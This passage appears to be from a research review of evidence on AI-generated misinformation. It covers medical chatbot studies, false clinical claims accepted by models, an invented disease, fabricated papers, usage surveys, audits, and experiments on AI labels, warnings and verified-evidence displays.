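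One reason for the loss is that people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Participants later supplied what was missing in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

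Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on a list of relevant conditions that four doctors had drawn up. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were on the list, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". These results fit the worry that readers can't tell good advice from bad when both read equally well, although a condition missing from the doctors' list was not necessarily a bad suggestion.

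The trial does not show that fluent errors led people into worse decisions. If participants had believed what the models told them, they would have named relevant conditions much more often than they did. They were also no worse at choosing a response than people who used a search engine. None of them was ill, but a real patient with a hemorrhage who followed the advice to lie down would have been in serious danger.

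The conversations took place between August and October 2024. Current models are much stronger, but that may not fix the problem, because a model's score on medical exam questions was largely unrelated to how well people did with its help. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, and their performance did not predict which cases real people would find hard. Models can also give bad advice when there is no misunderstanding. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic".

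### Models that accept clinical wording

Language models can also pass on mistakes in the medical text they read, for instance when they summarize hospital records. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, published by Mount Sinai, where several of the researchers work, explains that the falsehoods came from health myths on Reddit, short scenarios written by physicians, and single false recommendations that the researchers had added to real hospital discharge notes. One added recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted it.

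In a study covered by Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), language models accepted 32% of the false medical information they were given. They accepted almost 47% of it when it appeared in hospital notes and 9% when it appeared in Reddit posts. They were also more likely to agree with a falsehood if the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed it. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that a claim's wording affects whether these models accept it more than its truth does.

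That goes further than the comparison supports, because the hospital notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. Reddit myths are often well known, so a model's training data may include many corrections of them, while the advice about cold milk was new and appeared among true statements about a real patient. The physicians' scenarios also described clinical situations, yet Omar and colleagues found that the models seldom accepted the falsehoods in them, which is another reason for doubt. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to put the same false recommendation in both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

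Reuters reports that OpenAI's models were the least susceptible to the false claims, while other models accepted up to 63.6% of them. Larger models generally did better than small ones. The University of Nebraska Medical Center notes that models adapted for medicine did worse than general ones. The study involved no patients, so it shows a way for errors to spread, but not that anyone acted on one.

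### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye disease called bixonimania. It supposedly caused sore eyes and discolored eyelids in people who spent too long looking at screens. Her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints, and put jokes in the preprints so that no reader would take them seriously. They gave the lead author a name that translates as "lying loser", thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements, and wrote in one paper that it was made up.

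Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes answers from April 2024 in which Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how text from the web gets into a model's training data. But the first blog post about the disease appeared only in March, so these chatbots may have found it by searching the web rather than learned it from training data.

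Reports differ on how readily chatbots suggested bixonimania to people who had not heard of it. Schoenberger (2026), in *KI-Sprachmodelle in der Medizin*, an article in the Austrian magazine *profil*, writes that for a year and a half chatbots immediately gave this diagnosis to people who asked about itchy eyes. Osmanovic Thunström herself says, in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that when she described the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens.

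The preprints looked scientific but their content was absurd, so the chatbots evidently did not evaluate it. It is less clear that chatbots picked up the invented disease because of the scientific format. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that they picked up even the blog posts, and nothing else on the web contradicted her because she had made up the disease's name. She could have tested the effect of format by inventing two diseases and describing one only in blog posts and the other only in preprints.

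The hoax did fool some people. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Its writers had probably not read the preprint, since the joke title alone should have made them suspicious. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made the disease look more real to chatbots. *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026. *Nature* reported the hoax in April, and Schoenberger writes that chatbots then began to describe the disease as invented. None of these accounts identifies a patient who believed they had it.

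Osmanovic Thunström fears that others with worse motives could plant false medical claims. Researchers have also shown that people can set up chatbots to give health disinformation.

### Fabricated papers on Google Scholar

For *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024), Haider and colleagues searched the academic search engine for two stock ChatGPT phrases, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". They found 227 papers and judged that 139 of them involved undisclosed and probably deceptive use of a chatbot. Of the 139, 89 were in journals that the main citation databases don't list, 19 were in listed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers. Google Scholar showed them all alongside ordinary research and gave users no way to limit a search to peer-reviewed work.

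Twenty of the papers were about health and 27 about the environment. Haider and colleagues found copies of these 47 at 102 web addresses, so a journal's retraction would not remove a paper from the web. They worry about what they call "evidence hacking", the deliberate planting of false studies to influence a public debate.

The search could find only papers that still contained an obvious sign of pasted chatbot text. It would have missed carefully edited fakes, so 139 is not an estimate of the total. Because the papers it found were clumsy, they don't show that polished text persuades readers. Some may report real measurements in a chatbot's words. The researchers did not study readers, so they can't say whether the papers misled anyone.

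Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing no longer indicates a better paper when a model probably helped write it. Readers of an unfamiliar study therefore have to rely more on the journal, but the next case shows that the label "peer-reviewed" can mean little.

### A chatbot as lead author

In March 2025 the journal *Science of Climate Change* published *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Cohler, Legates and colleagues, 2025), which rejects the evidence that human emissions are warming the planet. The paper lists xAI's model Grok 3 beta as lead author, ahead of four people. It has the usual features of a research paper, including numbered references and the names of climate models and temperature records.

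Supporters of the paper emphasized its AI authorship as much as its argument. An AFP report in Tuoi Tre News (2025) described how people on social media promoted it as the first peer-reviewed climate research led by an AI, and as neutral and strictly logical. A blog post in its favor by Robert Malone, known for his contrarian positions on COVID-19, received more than a million views. Some people may therefore have trusted the paper because they thought an AI would be neutral, possibly without reading it.

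That neutrality is doubtful because people choose what material to give a model and what position to have it argue. Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?* found that the paper's authors had not made clear how they prompted Grok 3 or what material they gave it. It also reports that Grok 3 disavowed the paper when asked. This is weak evidence, since changing the question can often get a chatbot to defend or attack the same paper. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization, objects that peer review can be poor and that an AI can't take responsibility for a paper as an author must.

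The blog post's million views don't show how many readers changed their minds, and many of them probably doubted climate science already. The paper also spread beyond social media to the Alaska Legislature's website, which has a copy, though this doesn't show that any legislator believed it. None of the fact-checks measured whether the paper changed anyone's opinion.

### False references in a government report

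References are the easiest feature in the earlier table for a lay reader to check, but official documents can contain false ones. In May 2025 the US government's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission published a report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS soon found that at least seven of the studies the report cited did not exist. The report attributed one to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written it. *The Washington Post* found that some of the report's web links contained markers associated with OpenAI's tools, which suggests that someone had used a chatbot to gather sources. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the report with a corrected version.

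A claim with a false reference may still be true. Someone may have written the claim first and then asked a chatbot for a study to support it, and other research might support it. But a reader who saw hundreds of citations in a government report would reasonably have assumed that somebody had read them. The journalists exposed the false references within about a week, and there is no known case of the references misleading or harming anyone.

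### Health answers at the top of a search

Google's AI Overviews reach far more people than the papers described above, because these machine-written summaries appear above ordinary search results, while people find the papers only by looking for them or being sent a link. In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of the summaries' health advice. According to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), one summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said that doctors normally recommend the opposite, and that following the advice could make patients more likely to die.

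Another error looked more scientific. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) explains that when people searched for the normal range of liver tests, AI Overviews gave figures that ignored age, sex and ethnicity. The correct range depends on the patient, but a range without these qualifications looks more exact, and someone with liver disease could wrongly conclude from it that their result was normal. A lay reader could compare the figures with another website, but would notice the omission only if they knew that these factors matter.

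Google removed the summaries for two searches about liver tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed the removal two days after the Guardian reported it. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly different wordings of the same questions could still produce a summary. Google said it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies.

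Journalists and the specialists they consulted picked out these errors, so the examples don't show how often the summaries are wrong. A broader analysis, described in Petrova (2026), *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries aren’t*, found that one in nine claims in AI Overviews had no support in the source cited for it. That figure covers all subjects, not just health, and an unsupported claim may still be true. But it does mean the citations are less reliable than they appear, and they can raise trust even among people who never open them, as Ding and colleagues found with random citations.

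Experts told the Guardian that the advice could cause harm, but the reports on its investigation don't name a patient who was harmed by following it. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that such cases would be hard to find even if they were common. The only record of the advice is on the company's platform, users have no channel for reporting harm, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. If a cancer patient cut out fat because of a search summary and lost weight, a doctor who didn't ask about the search would probably attribute the weight loss to the cancer.

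## Surveys and audits of chatbots in everyday use

Without records of who came to harm, researchers could still estimate the damage by multiplying four quantities: how many questions people ask, the share of answers that are false, the share of those that people believe, and the share of those beliefs that they act on. With invented figures for a million questions about symptoms, the result is

1,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 4,800 cases of someone acting on a false answer.

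Polished prose mainly affects how many of a chatbot's false answers people believe. If clumsier prose lowered that share from 60% to 50%, 800 fewer people would act on a false answer, while halving the error rate would prevent 2,400 cases. Without a chatbot, these people would have looked elsewhere. If ordinary search results were wrong on 10% of the same questions and people believed half of those wrong results, 5,000 would act on something false, compared with 4,800 using the chatbot. The chatbot would then be slightly safer than the search engine, even though its errors were more convincing.

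Surveys show how many people ask chatbots questions, audits estimate how often the answers are false, and the experiments described earlier measure whether people believe what they read. Almost nobody has measured what people do after reading an answer. The existing figures also cover different questions, because auditors choose claims that a chatbot might get wrong and experimenters choose claims that suit a laboratory. Multiplying the figures together would therefore not give a reliable estimate of how many people believe false answers.

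### Who asks chatbots, and about what

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information, according to a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the report on the survey, also found that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

Getting news from a chatbot is much less common. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of American adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. But 65% never did, and only 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% were asking chatbots about the midterm elections three weeks before the vote.

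The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The University of Oxford, which houses the institute, says weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. Press Gazette notes that weekly use did not rise in the United States or Britain. This may be compatible with Pew's result, because someone can get news from a chatbot "sometimes" without doing so every week.

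In June 2026, 34% of American adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. A poll by the health research organization KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

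Many people also read machine-written answers without going to a chatbot. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of American adults came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% did so often or extremely often. All these surveys count people rather than questions, so someone who asks about one rash a year can count the same as someone who asks about a new symptom every day.

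### What people say about trust and what they do

Most people who use chatbots for health information don't rate them as very accurate. In a Pew survey that Healthcare Dive reported in April 2026, only 18% of users called them extremely or very accurate, though nearly half found them very convenient. In the June survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% of users said the information was extremely or very helpful, and only 5% said it was of little or no help. Someone can find an answer helpful as a quick starting point while doubting some of it. A low accuracy rating is therefore a poor guide to how much people will rely on the answer.

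Few chatbot users seem to check the sources of the news they get. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites the Digital News Report's finding that 44% of active users trusted AI-generated news and only 4% regularly clicked through to the sources. The 4% is self-reported, so researchers would need browsing records to learn how often users actually click and which answers lead them to do so.

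Confidence may be one reason few people verify what they read, as KFF suggests, but its poll's detailed questions about checking covered only social media users. In the poll, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. Regular use may have improved their judgment, or confident people may be more likely to use chatbots. The poll did not test anyone's ability, and confidence was a poor guide to ability among the inexperienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues.

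People sound less sure of themselves when asked how easy it is to tell what is true. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24% of those who got news from chatbots found this easy. Some people may find it hard but still be fairly confident that they can do it.

Haner reports that in August 2026, 57% of Americans who got news from chatbots said they encountered inaccurate information at least sometimes. Polished writing therefore does not hide every error, but the figure is poor evidence of how many errors go unnoticed. Readers who believe a false answer have no reason to report it, and they may also report a true one as inaccurate. If people became worse at spotting mistakes, the percentage would fall, and chatbots would appear to have improved.

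Evidence about what people do with health answers is even more limited. In a late-2025 Gallup survey of people who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 27% said they did so because they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% because they could not afford to (HealthDay, 2026). A false answer is more dangerous for these people because they may have no doctor to correct it. KFF found that people who use social media or AI at least weekly for health information are more likely to believe vaccine myths. But this comparison does not separate AI from social media, and people who already believe such myths may be more likely to seek health advice online.

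### Foreign propaganda as a test

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

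*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots clearly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected a false premise about a monastery. The chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), compared with 18 of 120 results pages (15%) for the search engines.

The comparison depends on how one counts the remaining chatbot answers, which NPR called "muddled". Counting them as failures would raise the chatbots' failure rate to about 25%, well above the search engines' 15%. But NPR's criterion was generous to search engines as well as chatbots, since a search page passed if it contained even one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, whether or not a reader would have clicked it.

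A chatbot's answer can mislead readers by leaving an important caveat until late in the text. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point* and described it at length, although *Le Point* had published no such story. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Someone who read only the opening would have seen a false story attributed to a respected magazine, without that caveat.

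The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. On average across the three search engines, the summaries failed to challenge a falsehood more often than the ordinary links did, though that average is a poor guide to what someone who uses only Google sees. These failures matter because far more people see summaries than get news from chatbots. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers gave useful context and links.

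Google's summaries also make some claims that their cited sources don't support, as the previous section described, but NPR reports that only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated.

### Why audits disagree

Other audits have produced quite different results. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. NewsGuard's own audit that year tested ten false claims. The table gives two rates for NPR and for the EBU and BBC, to show how much the definition of failure matters:

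| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | Foreign propaganda, half neutral and half leading | No challenge to the falsehood anywhere | 7% |
| NPR | The same | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
| EBU and BBC | General news | A major problem with accuracy | 20% |
| EBU and BBC | The same | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |
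| NewsGuard | Ten false claims, with neutral, leading and malicious questions | Repeating the false claim | About a third |

An accurate answer could still fail for crediting the wrong source, so the 45% is not the share of answers that would teach readers something false. NPR, however, checked only the main point of each answer, so a chatbot could debunk a false story, get a date wrong and still pass.

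How often a chatbot repeats a falsehood also depends on the kind of question. NewsGuard used malicious prompts, which TechBriefly (2025) describes as designed to get around safety measures. Suppose a chatbot repeats the falsehood in response to 15% of neutral questions, 25% of leading ones and 65% of malicious ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 35%, but a person who asks a neutral question has only a 15% risk of getting the falsehood. The average is more relevant to someone asking how easily a propagandist could misuse the chatbot.

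Chatbots have also become more willing to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that they answered all of NewsGuard's prompts that year, and that NewsGuard blamed this willingness for an increase in errors about breaking news. Declining to discuss a developing story keeps a chatbot from repeating falsehoods about it, but also leaves reasonable questions unanswered.

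Auditors also choose subjects on which mistakes are likely. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before publication and six afterwards. Of the 33, 27 concerned pictures or videos, such as a generated image of a broken window on a Ryanair flight. These failures to identify an image have little to do with facts missing from the training text.

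Full Fact counted 39 errors but did not give the number of questions, so an error rate cannot be calculated. OpenAI objected that the charity had used a developer channel instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But many of Full Fact's articles were probably online by then, and the chatbots could have drawn on them.

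Published corrections seem to help chatbots reject false claims. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to disprove, which could explain part of the gap. If corrections explain the rest, chatbots are least reliable in the first hours of a story, when readers have little else to check an answer against.

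For these reasons, no single error rate describes everyday use. Most questions to chatbots are not about recent propaganda or doctored pictures, so the audits probably overstate how often an ordinary answer is wrong. None of the audits measured whether users believed the errors.

### What happens to generated falsehoods online

Unlike chatbot errors, which reach people who ask a question, propaganda and fake posts have to find an audience. Two studies have examined how they fare outside the laboratory. *Generative propaganda*, also by Wack and colleagues, is the study of a state-backed website mentioned earlier. It compared readers' responses to articles from before and after the site adopted AI tools, and found the later ones about as persuasive, as the trials with GPT-3 would suggest. The site also published more articles after adopting the tools, but that does not guarantee more readers.

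In 2025, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied how misleading posts spread, using 91,452 posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes. AI-generated posts were more likely to go viral than other misleading posts, although they tended to come from smaller accounts. They were also slightly less believable and more often entertaining. People may have shared many of them because they were funny or striking, without believing them.

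The result is evidence against the idea that AI-made falsehoods spread because they are more credible, but it is weak evidence about polished prose. AI-generated misinformation on X includes fake pictures and videos, where writing hardly matters. And users can flag a post as AI-generated only if they recognize that it is, so well-written text that passed for human work would probably have been counted in the comparison group.

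### Demand, attention and the single answer

Some researchers think better-written falsehoods will make little difference because false stories were already plentiful. In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI were overblown, since most people saw few false stories and a small minority who wanted them did most of the reading. Suppose 10,000 people each read three false political articles a day. If models double the number available, those people still read 30,000 a day in total, because they have no more time to read.

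Simon, Altay and Mercier also argued that people could already write convincing falsehoods without AI, and that crude ones often worked just as well on an audience that wanted to agree. In 2025, Simon and Altay applied the argument to elections. Lawfare describes several analyses of the US presidential election that similarly found that falsehoods still came mostly from simple video edits, memes and manipulated headlines.

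This is a strong argument about articles and posts that compete for attention, and it fits the evidence from X, where believability does not seem to have driven the spread. It works less well for chatbots. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash wants the truth, but the chatbot supplies an answer whether it is right or wrong. That answer also doesn't have to compete for attention, because the person is waiting for it.

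eNCA's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* describes how social media users turned to chatbots to check claims during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan and encountered more falsehoods. These users had doubted a post and looked for a second opinion, as critics of misinformation recommend. A single answer from a chatbot may also have hidden any disagreement among its sources. Lawfare argues that the greater danger now is the false material that chatbots absorb and repeat.

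This reply is still limited for politics and news, because few people ask chatbots about them. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports a Pew poll of December 2025 in which only 1% of Americans turned first to chatbots for breaking news, compared with 28% for search engines. NPR's test also suggests that people who switch from search links to a chatbot may meet fewer unchallenged falsehoods. The reply is stronger for health, which a third of American adults already use chatbots for, and for AI search summaries, which appear whether or not users want them.

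A widely used chatbot can also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a question, while a false article reaches only its own readers. Chatbots can spread corrections in the same way. After Full Fact published its article, every model that had treated the fake Ryanair picture as real gave the right answer, although two Gemini models still described a generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission.

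## Tests of labels, warnings and displayed evidence

Platforms and AI companies can label text as AI-generated, warn readers that it may be wrong, correct particular errors, or show what evidence supports it. Some governments, including those of China and the European Union, already require labels. Researchers have tested all four remedies on readers, but many of the tests measured only whether trust went down.

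### Why lower trust is not enough

Suppose a chatbot gives someone 95 true answers and 5 false ones, and the person believes 80% of the true answers and 40% of the false ones. A warning then lowers both rates by 10 percentage points. On average, the person now believes 0.5 fewer false answers and 9.5 fewer true ones. Discernment, the difference between the two rates, stays at 40 points, but an experiment that used only false answers would make the warning look like a success.

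Pfänder and Altay found that people doubt true news more often than they believe false news, so making them more doubtful in general would worsen the more common mistake.

Discernment is an imperfect measure because it gives equal weight to believing a false claim and rejecting a true one. Someone might reasonably give up several true beliefs to avoid believing one piece of deadly medical advice. But a remedy that improves discernment can lower belief in the bad advice without lowering belief in true claims.

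A label or warning that appears on both true and false text gives readers no information about which is which. It can improve discernment only if it prompts readers to use what they already know or to look something up.

### Labels on AI-generated text

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them true. Each story had one headline written by a human and one by ChatGPT, and participants saw one of the two for each story. Half the participants rated the headlines' accuracy from 1 to 6, and the others rated how willing they were to share them.

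Labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while labeling them as false lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, so it left discernment roughly unchanged. The "false" label improved discernment because it appeared only on false headlines and had no significant effect on ratings of the true ones. Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, and the "false" label widened that gap by lowering the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.58 points. However, someone has to check a claim before labeling it false.

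Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than human-written ones for the same stories. This is some evidence that a model's wording can raise belief, though ChatGPT may also have changed which details the headlines mentioned. Labeling ChatGPT's headlines as AI lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, roughly cancelling the advantage.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label lowered ratings when the researchers said AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when they gave no explanation. It had no significant effect when they said AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. Without an explanation, readers apparently assume that AI did everything. A study described in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* similarly found that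 people considered messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted". A propagandist who invents a falsehood and has a model polish it could therefore truthfully label it "AI-assisted" and lose little credibility.

Labels may do less to change how persuasive a text is. Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policy questions that people seldom debate, such as whether colleges should pay athletes salaries. Participants rated their support for its position from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The messages raised their support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference. Given the margin of error, the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. Participants had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those shown it believed it.

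*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the label attributed the message to an expert AI model trained in US policy. This is more flattering than an ordinary label and may have worked partly as a recommendation. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors, so the experiment can't show whether a label protects people from falsehoods. A label that made an accurate message less persuasive would not obviously be better.

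Other experiments have found that labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as an AI's work than as a person's. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds after reading it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured that change in opinion.

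### A label that made falsehoods more credible

A Chinese experiment found that an AI label can make readers worse at telling accurate posts from false ones. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumors that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. The survey software randomly gave some posts a red label that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The 433 participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

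The label lowered ratings of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised ratings of false posts by 0.71. People rated accurate posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones without the label and about 0.09 points lower with it, so the label eliminated their discernment.

Lin and Zhang had predicted the opposite. They suggest that readers see machines as objective, which helps claims that sound factual, but miss the human expertise they expect behind a good explanation. They also note that people in China tend to have more favorable attitudes towards AI. Consistent with this, the label raised the credibility of false posts about food safety less among people with more negative attitudes towards AI, though attitudes made no such difference for posts about disease.

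The result needs repeating with more posts, because the experiment used only two accurate and two false ones on each subject. The researchers also chose false posts that a pilot group had found unconvincing, with average ratings between 1.5 and 2.5. If readers already found a false post credible, its rating would have less room to rise. The experiments by Altay and Gilardi showed no such reversal, so the effect may depend on the country, the subject or the wording of the label.

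### Warnings and corrections

People can become more suspicious of AI in general and still believe a particular article. Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested this in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), using articles ChatGPT wrote in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, some participants first read a passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and make things up. Others saw ChatGPT's standard notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", after the article. Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements about economic policy.

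The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced their views as much as before. The standard notice had no significant effect on either.

In the second experiment, with 620 people, the article contained invented experts and statistics. The researchers tested a longer warning before the article, a 77-word correction after it, and both together. The correction explained that fact-checkers had found much of the evidence to be wrong, and it listed some criticisms of the theory. It reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The warning reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that correcting works better than warning. When people received both, their views could not be distinguished from those of people who had not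 read the article.

Spearing and colleagues think the warned readers were suspicious but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws, which the correction then pointed out. That is plausible, but trickle-down economics is a disputed position, and someone can agree that lower taxes help everyone without believing an invented statistic. No participant read an honest article on the same subject, so it is impossible to calculate discernment. A list of criticisms might have reduced agreement after an honest article too.

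A simple warning did improve discernment in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3.5 answered 54 general questions in three ways: truthfully, with a subtle falsehood and with an obvious one. In one example, the true answer gave a color as white, the subtle falsehood gave it as pale violet, and the obvious one gave it as neon green, a fact supposedly kept secret by the world's space agencies. Each of 419 Americans rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. About half of the participants saw a notice with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

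| Average accuracy rating | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle falsehoods | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious falsehoods | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| True answers minus subtle falsehoods | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| True answers minus obvious falsehoods | 1.42 | 1.70 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers without changing ratings of true ones, as a good warning should. People recognized 32% of the subtle falsehoods as inaccurate with the warning, a modest improvement on 25% without it. They also clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but were just as willing to "like" or share them.

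The test conditions favored the warning, because two-thirds of the answers were false and people could answer many of the questions from general knowledge. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rare illness has less knowledge to draw on, as do most readers of an article about tax policy. This lack of knowledge may be why the notice in the first experiment by Spearing and colleagues had no effect, though the notice also appeared only once, after the article.

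In the first of two German experiments on a fictional chatbot called ChatAI, published in 2026, 508 adults read a conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. This doesn't show that the disclaimer failed, because all the information was correct and the researchers did not test whether the disclaimer changed belief in false answers. Nahar and colleagues also found that a warning didn't change ratings of correct answers. Many participants may not have noticed the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about whether they had received it.

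In the second experiment, 1,059 people read equivalent information, which the researchers attributed to either the chatbot or a scientist. Readers rated its credibility at 5.38 out of 7 when it was attributed to the scientist and 4.96 when it was attributed to the chatbot. They also found it more credible when it appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than all at once. A chatbot's format may thus add some credibility even if its wording stays the same.

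### Displaying the evidence

A display of evidence can give readers information about the specific text they are reading, which a general label or warning does not. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 81 people who read short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea or quantum computing. Some summaries were true. Others were fabrications of similar length and style, such as one that credited the invention of silk to an emperor of a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty". Each person read one summary with no signal, one with a "Made with AI" label, and one beside a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified and by which sources. They rated each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

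| Signal | True summaries | False summaries | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 (quantum computing) | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | −0.50 |
| AI label | 6.70 (silk, matcha) | 5.04 (quantum computing) | +1.66 |
| Verified claims | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) | 3.93 (matcha) | +4.15 |

With no signal, people rated the false summaries slightly higher than the true ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Compared with no signal, the panel raised ratings of true summaries by 2.30 points and lowered those of false ones by 2.35, so discernment (the true rating minus the false rating) rose by 4.65. The AI label raised discernment by 2.16. In Zhang and colleagues' results, true summaries scored 0.92 points higher with the label than without it, although they argue that such labels unfairly penalize accurate text.

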